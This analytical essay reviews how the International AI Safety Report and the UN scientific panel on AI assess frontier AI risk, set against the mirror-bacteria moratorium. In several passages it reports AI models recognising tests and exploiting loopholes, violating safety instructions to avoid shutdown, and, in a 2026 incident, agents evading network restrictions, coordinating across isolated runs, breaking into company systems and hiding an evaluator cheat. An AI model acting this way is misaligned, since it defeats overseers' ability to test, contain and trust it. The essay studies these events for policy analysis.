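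Speakers at the National Academies workshop in September 2025 said that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing, and that opinions varied widely on how immune systems would respond. Experiments with harmless mirror molecules could settle some of these questions, but only making a mirror bacterium could show for certain whether it would survive and spread in the wild. Esvelt replies that no critic has seriously tested the hypothesis that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic, and that the remaining uncertainty is mainly about which bacterium would be worst.

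Esvelt is right that the critics have not shown mirror bacteria to be safe, but the signatories have not shown how likely a catastrophe is. This matters little to the main recommendation, because people who disagree completely about the size of the danger can still agree not to build something that hardly anyone needs. When scientists met in 2025 to mark 50 years since Asilomar, nobody argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks, according to a *Science* report quoted in slides at the National Academies.

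### Why the warnings worked quickly

The remoteness of a danger doesn't fully explain how quickly biologists responded. A technology that doesn't exist yet is easier to give up, but recombinant DNA was already in use in 1974 and the pause still held. Remoteness can also weaken a warning by making the danger seem less urgent. The British roundtable concluded that mirror organisms were probably at least decades away and that preparations should be proportionate to those timescales. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time to a mirror bacterium.

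The small number of laboratories is a better explanation because it applies to both cases. Eleven signatories in 1974 could reach most of the people able to do the experiments, nearly all of whom depended on public grants. In the mirror case, a few funders could cut off the main sources of money. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate that creating mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Nobody had spent anything close to that, so when the researchers gave up the plan, no factories had to close and few people stood to lose their jobs.

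Commercial stakes probably mattered most, and the mirror case offers a rough test. Mirror molecules are already useful in medicine: more than 20 approved drugs contain at least one "right-handed" amino acid, according to The Straits Times. Even the scientists who issued the warning want most research on such molecules to continue without new restrictions. Nobody has a product that needs a mirror organism, and hardly anyone defends making one. Scientists disagree about what lies between the two, above all mirror ribosomes, reversed versions of the structures that make proteins in cells. Adamala would draw the line at these ribosomes, while Zhu thinks they could produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry does. So scientists' agreement weakens at about the point where the work might become profitable, though that could be partly because the danger is also less clear at that stage.

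Developers of a technology with large investors can still do some of what the biologists did. They can invite outside specialists to look for flaws in the case for danger, and a warning from people who had hoped to build the technology will be taken seriously. But developers are less able to stop the work. The July 2026 American rule applies to federally funded research but not private research. That matters little while no company wants a mirror bacterium, but Glass said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained.

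The biologists could also ask for a ban without estimating how likely disaster was, because a ban would have given up almost no benefits. When a technology already earns money and does useful work, as frontier AI does, a government has to weigh those benefits against the risk. An assessment concluding only that catastrophe cannot be ruled out would help much less with that decision.

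## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* dates back to the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed a global expert panel a week earlier. He told the summit that the way governments set up the IPCC had inspired the idea (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

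The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) sets out the mandate for a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support the report, which would summarise existing research and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. Britain supplied the secretariat and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work.

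| Date | Publication | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Summit in Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full edition | Summit in Paris |
| October 2025 | First key update | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| November 2025 | Second key update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full edition | Summit in New Delhi |

The first full edition drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Nine months later, its leaders wrote that the field was advancing far too fast for a single annual report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). They issued the two shorter updates to address this. Nothing further appears to have come out between February and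 early December 2026, although frontier AI changed a great deal in those ten months.

### Who controls the text

A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, companies, and civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to use, incorporating them "where appropriate". The advisory panel gives only technical feedback. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report. In his foreword to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had been important to him that the British government agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

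No government can block a sentence in the International AI Safety Report, whereas any delegation can when the IPCC approves a summary line by line. The most obvious benefit is speed. The interim report came out six months after the summit commissioned it, while an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. The report can also include findings that are awkward for the countries and companies that review it. For example, the 2026 edition states that outsiders know little about how developers build and test their most advanced models, and least about the systems that companies use only internally.

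The drawback is that governments commit to very little. A government whose nominee has commented on a draft of the AI report can ignore it without contradicting itself, unlike a government that has approved an IPCC summary. The disclaimer also states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

The ozone assessments also worked well without line-by-line approval, but after 1987 they informed treaty meetings that could tighten the rules. The AI report is published before summits, so ministers may well read it, but none of the decisions they have to make there depend on it.

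The report may also lose some legitimacy because of Britain's role. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 edition's secretariat are at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government holds the copyright, and Ali's article for Princeton University introduced the first edition as a "U.K. government report". The AI report has no neutral sponsor like the World Meteorological Organization, whose name appeared on the first joint ozone report.

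### Why the 2026 edition covers less

The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as well as the dangers of advanced systems. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, so a careful synthesis is most valuable there. Second, the United Nations had set up a scientific panel on AI that could cover the wider social effects. The narrower scope is also closer to the Bletchley mandate, which had asked for a report on frontier AI.

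Some people had objected to that focus before the first report was published. In a reaction to the Bletchley summit on a University of Oxford page, one academic warned that frontier AI should not become an excuse for failing to regulate well-established harms. The 2026 edition partly addresses this objection, because it still has sections on scams and sexual deepfakes, jobs, and people's ability to make their own decisions. But it lacks the interim report's sections on market concentration and the AI divide between rich and poor countries. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch, Bengio worried that the use of AI to preserve monopolies or entrench politicians gets too little attention, although the report he chairs could have given it more.

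Narrowing the scope also made consensus harder to reach, because the 2026 edition concentrates on questions where experts have less evidence. Researchers have studied bias and privacy for many years, and they know much more about those subjects than about whether people could lose control of an AI system.

### Findings on capabilities and risks

The nearest thing to a plain statement of consensus in the 2026 edition is a pair of lists. Most experts agree, according to Bengio and colleagues, that AI systems can:

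- hold fluent conversations in many languages
- write and correct code for narrow, well-defined tasks
- create very realistic images and short videos
- solve exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level
- contribute to research, for example by reviewing literature.

Most experts also agree that the systems cannot complete multi-day projects on their own, avoid false statements with very high reliability, do useful housework as robots, solve maths and science problems that need new insight, or perform as well in languages with little text online as in others. Part of this list, notably the entry on new insight, was out of date before the year ended.

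Bengio and colleagues call AI's uneven capabilities "jagged". In one study, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. An agent that could handle a long series of steps on the web might fail because of a pop-up advertisement. Evidence on AI's usefulness conflicts. Some studies found that programmers finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster with AI, while another found that it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they thought it had made them faster.

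The findings on risk combine what researchers have observed with what they cannot yet judge:

| Risk | Finding | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices | How far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still stops people |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text | Whether real-world use, which is not yet widespread, will grow |
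| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously | How future systems will behave, since the evidence is largely theory, modelling and laboratory studies |
| Jobs | No effect on overall employment so far, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations | Whether new jobs will make up for those lost |

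It is hard to say whether the report raises urgency. Its entry on loss of control, for example, should calm readers who feared an immediate catastrophe but worry those who thought the idea pure fantasy. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that researchers now had early evidence of deception and cheating by frontier models.

The International AI Safety Report finds that AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and at exploiting loopholes in the tests. This weakens the basis of the report's other findings. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its developer could miss a dangerous capability, and so could any assessment that relies on the developer's results.

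The IPCC uses fixed terms for confidence, so readers can follow a finding from one edition to the next. The summary of the AI report has no such ratings, which makes changes in the experts' judgement harder to trace. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim report, noted only that experts had different views on the risk of losing control. The 2026 wording is more specific, but a reader can't tell whether the experts' views moved closer together or the writers asked a narrower question.

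Publicity can also change the message. The 2026 edition highlights that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), instead says that AI can complete some tasks of "multiple hours". Both statements are defensible, since the first is based on an 80% success rate and the second on about 50%, but the release does not mention the difference.

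### Three paths to 2030

Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its recent pace, or it could accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

The middle path is the easiest to put in numbers. The length of the software tasks that AI agents complete with 80% success had been doubling about every seven months, and stood at roughly half an hour in late 2025. The 49 months from December 2025 to January 2030 allow seven doublings:

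$$0.5\ \text{hours} \times 2^{49/7} = 64\ \text{hours}$$

That is eight working days, which fits the report's projection of tasks lasting several days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues warn that the test tasks are tidier than real work and that many employers would need a success rate well above 80%.

To make the paths concrete, they used four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which divides the first path into two:

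| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can operate a computer but struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks under broad direction | Fifty years of steady growth in the power of computer chips |
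| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, though mostly not at physical work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the four scenarios, and they acknowledge that experts have little consensus on which is most likely. A minister can therefore plan for whichever scenario is cheapest, much as delegates once cited whichever national ozone report suited them. Bengio and colleagues sensibly recommend planning for several scenarios at once, but a government would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

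In a pilot study, researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and generalist forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI had come to outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. Even the 8% estimate is more informative than the word "plausible", and it is high enough to matter to a government.

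The chapter is less consistent about how much the computing power used to train the largest models could grow by 2030. Its key points give a figure of 125-fold, but the main text gives about 3,000-fold if the current trend of fivefold growth a year continues. At that rate, computing power would grow 125-fold in only three years and about 3,000-fold in five. The lower figure may come from an older forecast, but an official who reads only the key points will expect a much smaller increase than the main text describes.

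### How far experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues could avoid asking how likely a catastrophe is, because their task was to summarise evidence. When surveys include the question, answers range from nearly zero to nearly certain. Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites an estimate of nearly zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, and one of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also cites a much larger survey by AI Impacts, in which about 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

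In Field's own survey, they split into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that expects it to become an uncontrollable agent. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
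| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only about ten of the participants were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and only a tenth of the people Field emailed took part. The gap on the first two statements is probably too wide to be an accident of sampling, but the exact averages deserve little weight.

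Field suggests that many experts are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. In the survey, 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals, or knew only the name. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so concern may lead to familiarity. In an experiment within the survey, reading essays on AI risk barely changed anyone's views, which also counts against Field's explanation.

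Disagreement about timing is probably as important. Safety researchers were more inclined than the others to think that existing methods could lead to AGI, and 42% of all participants agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 78% wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about 20% must have agreed with both statements. A headline that "78% of experts are concerned" would misleadingly present these participants as alarmed, when they thought the risks deserved researchers' attention but were too remote to worry about.

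These surveys predate the advances of 2026, and opinions about timing in particular have probably shifted since. According to Field, the release of ChatGPT had already changed researchers' answers once.

People on both sides of the debate over AI risk worked on the report. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could endanger human civilisation, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. They could contribute to the same text because most of it concerns what current systems do in tests, where those tests fail, and which questions lack evidence. People can agree on all of that and still disagree about whether to expect a disaster, so the consensus does not cover the question a worried voter would most like answered.

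### The chair's opinions and the missing recommendations

Anyone who wants to dismiss the report can easily point to Bengio's own views. He has warned publicly that AI could endanger civilisation, and he told Transformer that an international agreement on AI would be in countries' rational interest. He made that second point as a researcher, not as chair, but few newspaper readers will notice the distinction. Robert Watson, by contrast, largely kept his views on regulation to himself while he chaired the ozone assessment.

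His defenders can reply that the writing team shares control of the content and that the advisers include prominent sceptics. The text also supports them, since a report written to alarm people would be unlikely to state that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, or that AI has had no effect on overall employment.

The report's lack of recommendations has drawn fewer complaints, since governments asked for it, but it limits what the report can do. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria named the experiments they wanted stopped, and funders stopped paying for them. The AI report describes options, such as testing before release, incident reporting and layered safeguards, and leaves the choice to others. Bengio told Transformer that risk management was falling behind capabilities, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Stephen Clare, one of the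 two lead writers, was even less specific, telling China Daily that the priority for policymakers, whatever their views on policy, was to understand a "potentially quite wild situation".

However, a recommendation might have lost the report some supporters. Its advisory panel includes nominees from China, Saudi Arabia, India and the European Union, whose governments would be unlikely to agree on how to regulate AI companies. They could more easily agree that companies' safety tests have become less reliable.

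### Traces of influence

The report's influence on other documents is clearest in a research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out the safety problems scientists should work on. The agenda drew its proposals from the report and other recent agendas, but it is not fully independent of the report. Bengio sits on the agenda's 14-member steering committee, as do three of the report's senior advisers, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

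The idea of an evidence dilemma has also spread. In its preliminary report, released in July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI told governments that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, and he chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In both cases, it is hard to separate the influence of the International AI Safety Report from that of its writers, who would presumably have brought the same ideas anyway. Clark and colleagues similarly found that the influence of environmental assessments came largely from contact between scientists and officials.

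Evidence that the report changed a government's decision is harder to find. According to a written statement in UK Parliament records, all the countries at Bletchley welcomed the plan for a report, but the statement predates the first edition, so it shows support for the plan and can't show the report's influence. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw drew attention to "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises particular safeguards if its model reaches a particular capability. Ministers risk little by writing a foreword, though, and Bengio told Transformer before the New Delhi summit that he did not expect it to produce treaties. The report was still reaching new audiences in September 2026, when a Kenyan university hosted a presentation of it, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

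The number of AI companies with frameworks for managing the risks of their models more than doubled in 2025, the year the report's first full edition came out, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). But leading companies had promised to publish such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, eight months before that edition, and their promise explains the increase better than the report does. New laws were also beginning to make some of these practices mandatory, which gave companies another reason to adopt them.

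### The United States and the 2026 edition

The US government took part at first. Saif Khan, an official from the Department of Commerce, sat on the advisory panel for the interim report, and the 2025 edition also named the department. The 2026 edition lists nominees from New Zealand and from every country that agreed to the project at Bletchley except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

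Washington does not seem to have given a reason, so it is unclear whether the content played any part. The Trump administration had already shown its dislike of the wider effort at the Paris summit in 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). At the New Delhi summit, two weeks after the 2026 edition came out, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The administration had also left the IPCC in January 2026, so a general retreat from international bodies is the likelier explanation.

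The refusal did not delay the report, because no government has to approve it. But the independence that protected the text also made it easy for a government to withhold its support, and the country that did so is home to most of the leading AI developers.

In the autumn of 2026, France asked the other G7 countries to form a group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States would not join the other six in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). American companies have been more willing to take part than their government. The firms that build many of the most capable models reviewed the 2026 edition of the report, which the US government declined to endorse.

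## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In August 2025, a United Nations General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss what to do about it. The panel has a wider membership and covers a broader subject than the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, who already chaired that report, co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

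### The mandate and the vote on members

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing studies on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report, but do no new research. They can also write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The reports must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and cannot cover military AI.

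More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to a notice by the United Nations (2026). The Secretary-General, António Guterres, drew up the final list, which could include no more than two people with the same nationality or employer.

The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but member states disagreed in February 2026 over appointing the panel's members. The United States requested a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but thought the expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of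 interest. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. The other 72 member states did not vote.

Governments had also argued about how much control they should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted to give it some administrative guidance and have more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. This account comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries. The resolution gives governments no part in drafting or approving the reports. It also leaves out most of the panel's working rules, because governments could not agree on them. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states settles such rules.

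The panel's independence from companies and the UN is less clear. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments had not wanted to leave the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy goals, but that office now coordinates the secretariat.

### A report written in six weeks

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. Ressa said at the launch that they had written it in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

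The findings cover seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability.

The panel found that progress in AI capabilities had not slowed and might be accelerating. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, they rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cited a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

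The panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with these gains. Developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and there is no scientific guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel adds that tests are becoming less trustworthy. It concludes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but does not say how likely these are or when they might occur.

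Much of the report concerns who benefits from AI and who is left out. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Current models serve most of the world's 7,000 languages poorly. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

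### The floor and the ceiling

Ressa told reporters that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", which she also called "the minimum we all agree on". She explained that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move toward the centre rather than the most alarming claim, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

A warning from the panel is a minimum that every member accepts only if all 40 members must sign it. Suppose each member has a limit, the strongest warning he or she would sign. If all 40 must sign, the most cautious member's limit determines the text. If four may object, the fifth most cautious member's limit determines it. If 20 may object, the wording ends up near the middle of the group, and half the members may think it too strong.

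The panel's own rule is looser than that. Its disclaimer describes the content as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. It also calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel does not explain how it decides when members disagree. The British representative had asked for that explanation in February. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether 25 or 40 members supported a given sentence.

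At least one passage appears to go beyond a minimum. The main takeaway of the chapter on AI science is that the field is advancing toward networks of agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". The chapter's outline of the future runs from larger models in the short term to exponential acceleration in the long term. The *International AI Safety Report* treated acceleration as only one of three plausible paths. Bengio's answer at the launch was more cautious than the chapter. He stressed that progress might stop, continue or speed up, and said he was agnostic about which would happen.

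What the members left out was not necessarily more alarming than what they kept, though the image of a floor also implies that it was. A requirement for agreement removes contested claims whether they are alarming or reassuring. A member who expected AI to level off soon, or who thought the laboratory tests of deception were unrealistic, would have had as much trouble getting that view into the text as one who expected a catastrophe.

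The more serious omission is disagreement among the panel's own members. The panel describes its mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus, and it does this reasonably well for economics. For example, it reports that employment has fallen by about 15% in relative terms among young American workers in exposed occupations, while Danish data show almost no effect. On loss of control, it reports that reliable methods are lacking but not how far apart its 40 members are on the danger. Tucker and colleagues call the result a "smoothed" consensus and want the panel to publish competing views and use fixed terms to state its confidence. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range is a good reason to take that advice, because there too experts could not agree on the most worrying possibility, and it was left out of the headline figures.

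Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers AI's present harms in less depth. This is less convincing, because only two of the eight cross-cutting findings are mainly about advancing capabilities and the control of agents. The others deal with the concentration of the industry, unequal access, the conditions for using AI well, misinformation and human rights. Their objection to the evidence is stronger. The panel warns that developers design most safety tests themselves, but it relies heavily on benchmark scores and similar material from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

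### Acceptance across rival states

The panel's report makes no recommendations, which the panel hopes will allow governments hostile to one another to use it. The panel's members include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli. Ressa said that national differences had not been the hardest part of the work, and that leaving out recommendations made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

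There are some signs of this in Beijing. China's state news agency, Xinhua, relayed the findings without criticism, though it mostly quoted the panel's press release. Its coverage included Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. When the panel presented its work in Geneva, Song Haitao, one of its Chinese members, spoke on governance. 王 and 陈 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, that Song said poorer countries lacked the capacity to assess and audit AI systems and that China was helping them to build it through the UN. Because the panel's report covers seven domains, each government can stress the part that suits it.

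China also gave up little by supporting the panel. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which would tentatively have its headquarters in Shanghai.

The consensus rule could not have won US support, because the United States objected to any UN role in the subject, and softening the panel's text would not have answered that objection. The United States also objected before the panel had written anything. The vote by 117 governments to approve the panel's members is likewise limited as evidence of support for its findings, since there were none at the time.

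### "Do not wait"

Reporters at the launch kept asking what governments should do. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Another said that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth, as had happened to some extent in the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

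Guterres had no such constraint. He opened the event, drew what he called a single lesson from the report, told governments "Do not wait", and left before the questions out of respect for the panel's independence, as the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) shows. The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put the co-chairs' own words beside his, and the message becomes stronger with each speaker:

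| Source | Message |
|---|---|
| Report | The gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. |
| Bengio | Science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. |
| Ressa | The risks to societies, to security and to our species are too high. |
| Guterres | The cost of waiting is rising, and leaders should act together without delay. |

The report provides evidence that the danger could be severe and that the technology is moving quickly. It does not include an estimate of how near the danger is, or a recommendation that governments put it ahead of other problems. Guterres is the one calling for AI to come first, and he makes a political argument that the longer countries go without common rules for AI, the less influence they and their citizens will have over how it turns out. He may well be right, but no finding in the seven domains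 establishes this.

This division of labour lets a government that dislikes the Secretary-General's advice, "do not wait", reject it and still use the panel's evidence. But the panel separates evidence from advice less strictly than the co-chairs suggested. It writes that agentic AI "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. It also describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for talks between developers, governments and scientists, which is awkward because the panel is itself a UN body. The National wrote that the report "urged governments" to cooperate more and invest in expertise, which misstates the panel's mandate but fairly reflects how the text reads.

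Other coverage was more restrained. The Standard's Reuters summary, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, gave the benefits and risks roughly equal weight and mentioned the languages and the supercomputers as well as loss of control. Such coverage shows that the report reached the press in several regions, but not whether readers became more worried.

### The Geneva dialogue

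Five days after publication, more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The meeting had no power to decide anything. The resolution provides for discussions and a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

Governments' priorities beforehand are unusually well documented because the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

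Governments' speeches in Geneva give little sign that the report changed this order. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, according to IISD. The EU asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, but the White House sent an adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Days after the panel warned that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI said that his country would bring AI agents into 50% of government operations within two years. He also asked others to regulate the effects of AI instead of the technology (WAM's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)).

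The delegates also did not share a view of what the problem was. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. EJIL: Talk! concludes that access to the technology was the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. At a neighbouring summit, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

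A week is very little time for a report to change national policy, but there is some evidence of a smaller effect. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting of policy specialists held later in July. Several participants thought the report had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity, while others found the Geneva discussions abstract. The remarks are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any of the speakers had a stake in the panel's success.

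### The first thematic brief

The panel had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, but incidents between May and July 2026 changed the order. During that period, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

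The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September. The report assesses this incident using the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Like the July report, it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It finds that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It also reviews how fields such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and presents their methods as options rather than recommendations.

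The tone was sharper than in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The change in tone probably came more from the evidence than from the consensus rule, since the members now had an actual break-in to assess. The brief also covers one subject instead of seven, which left less to negotiate. Its weakness is that the panel released it as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

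World leaders were gathering in New York that day for the General Assembly, and 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres backed the brief, welcomed the declaration and noted its call to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Unless the 22 governments had seen a draft of the brief, it probably didn't prompt the declaration, because the two came out on the same day and the governments must have begun work on a common text well before that. The incident itself is the likelier cause of both. Governments also had other reasons to be thinking about AI agents, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council that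 week, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

### Plans for May 2027

The panel will present its next annual report at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will by then be three to eight times what it was in the preliminary report's data. Thematic briefs can cover some of the developments between reports, as the September brief did.

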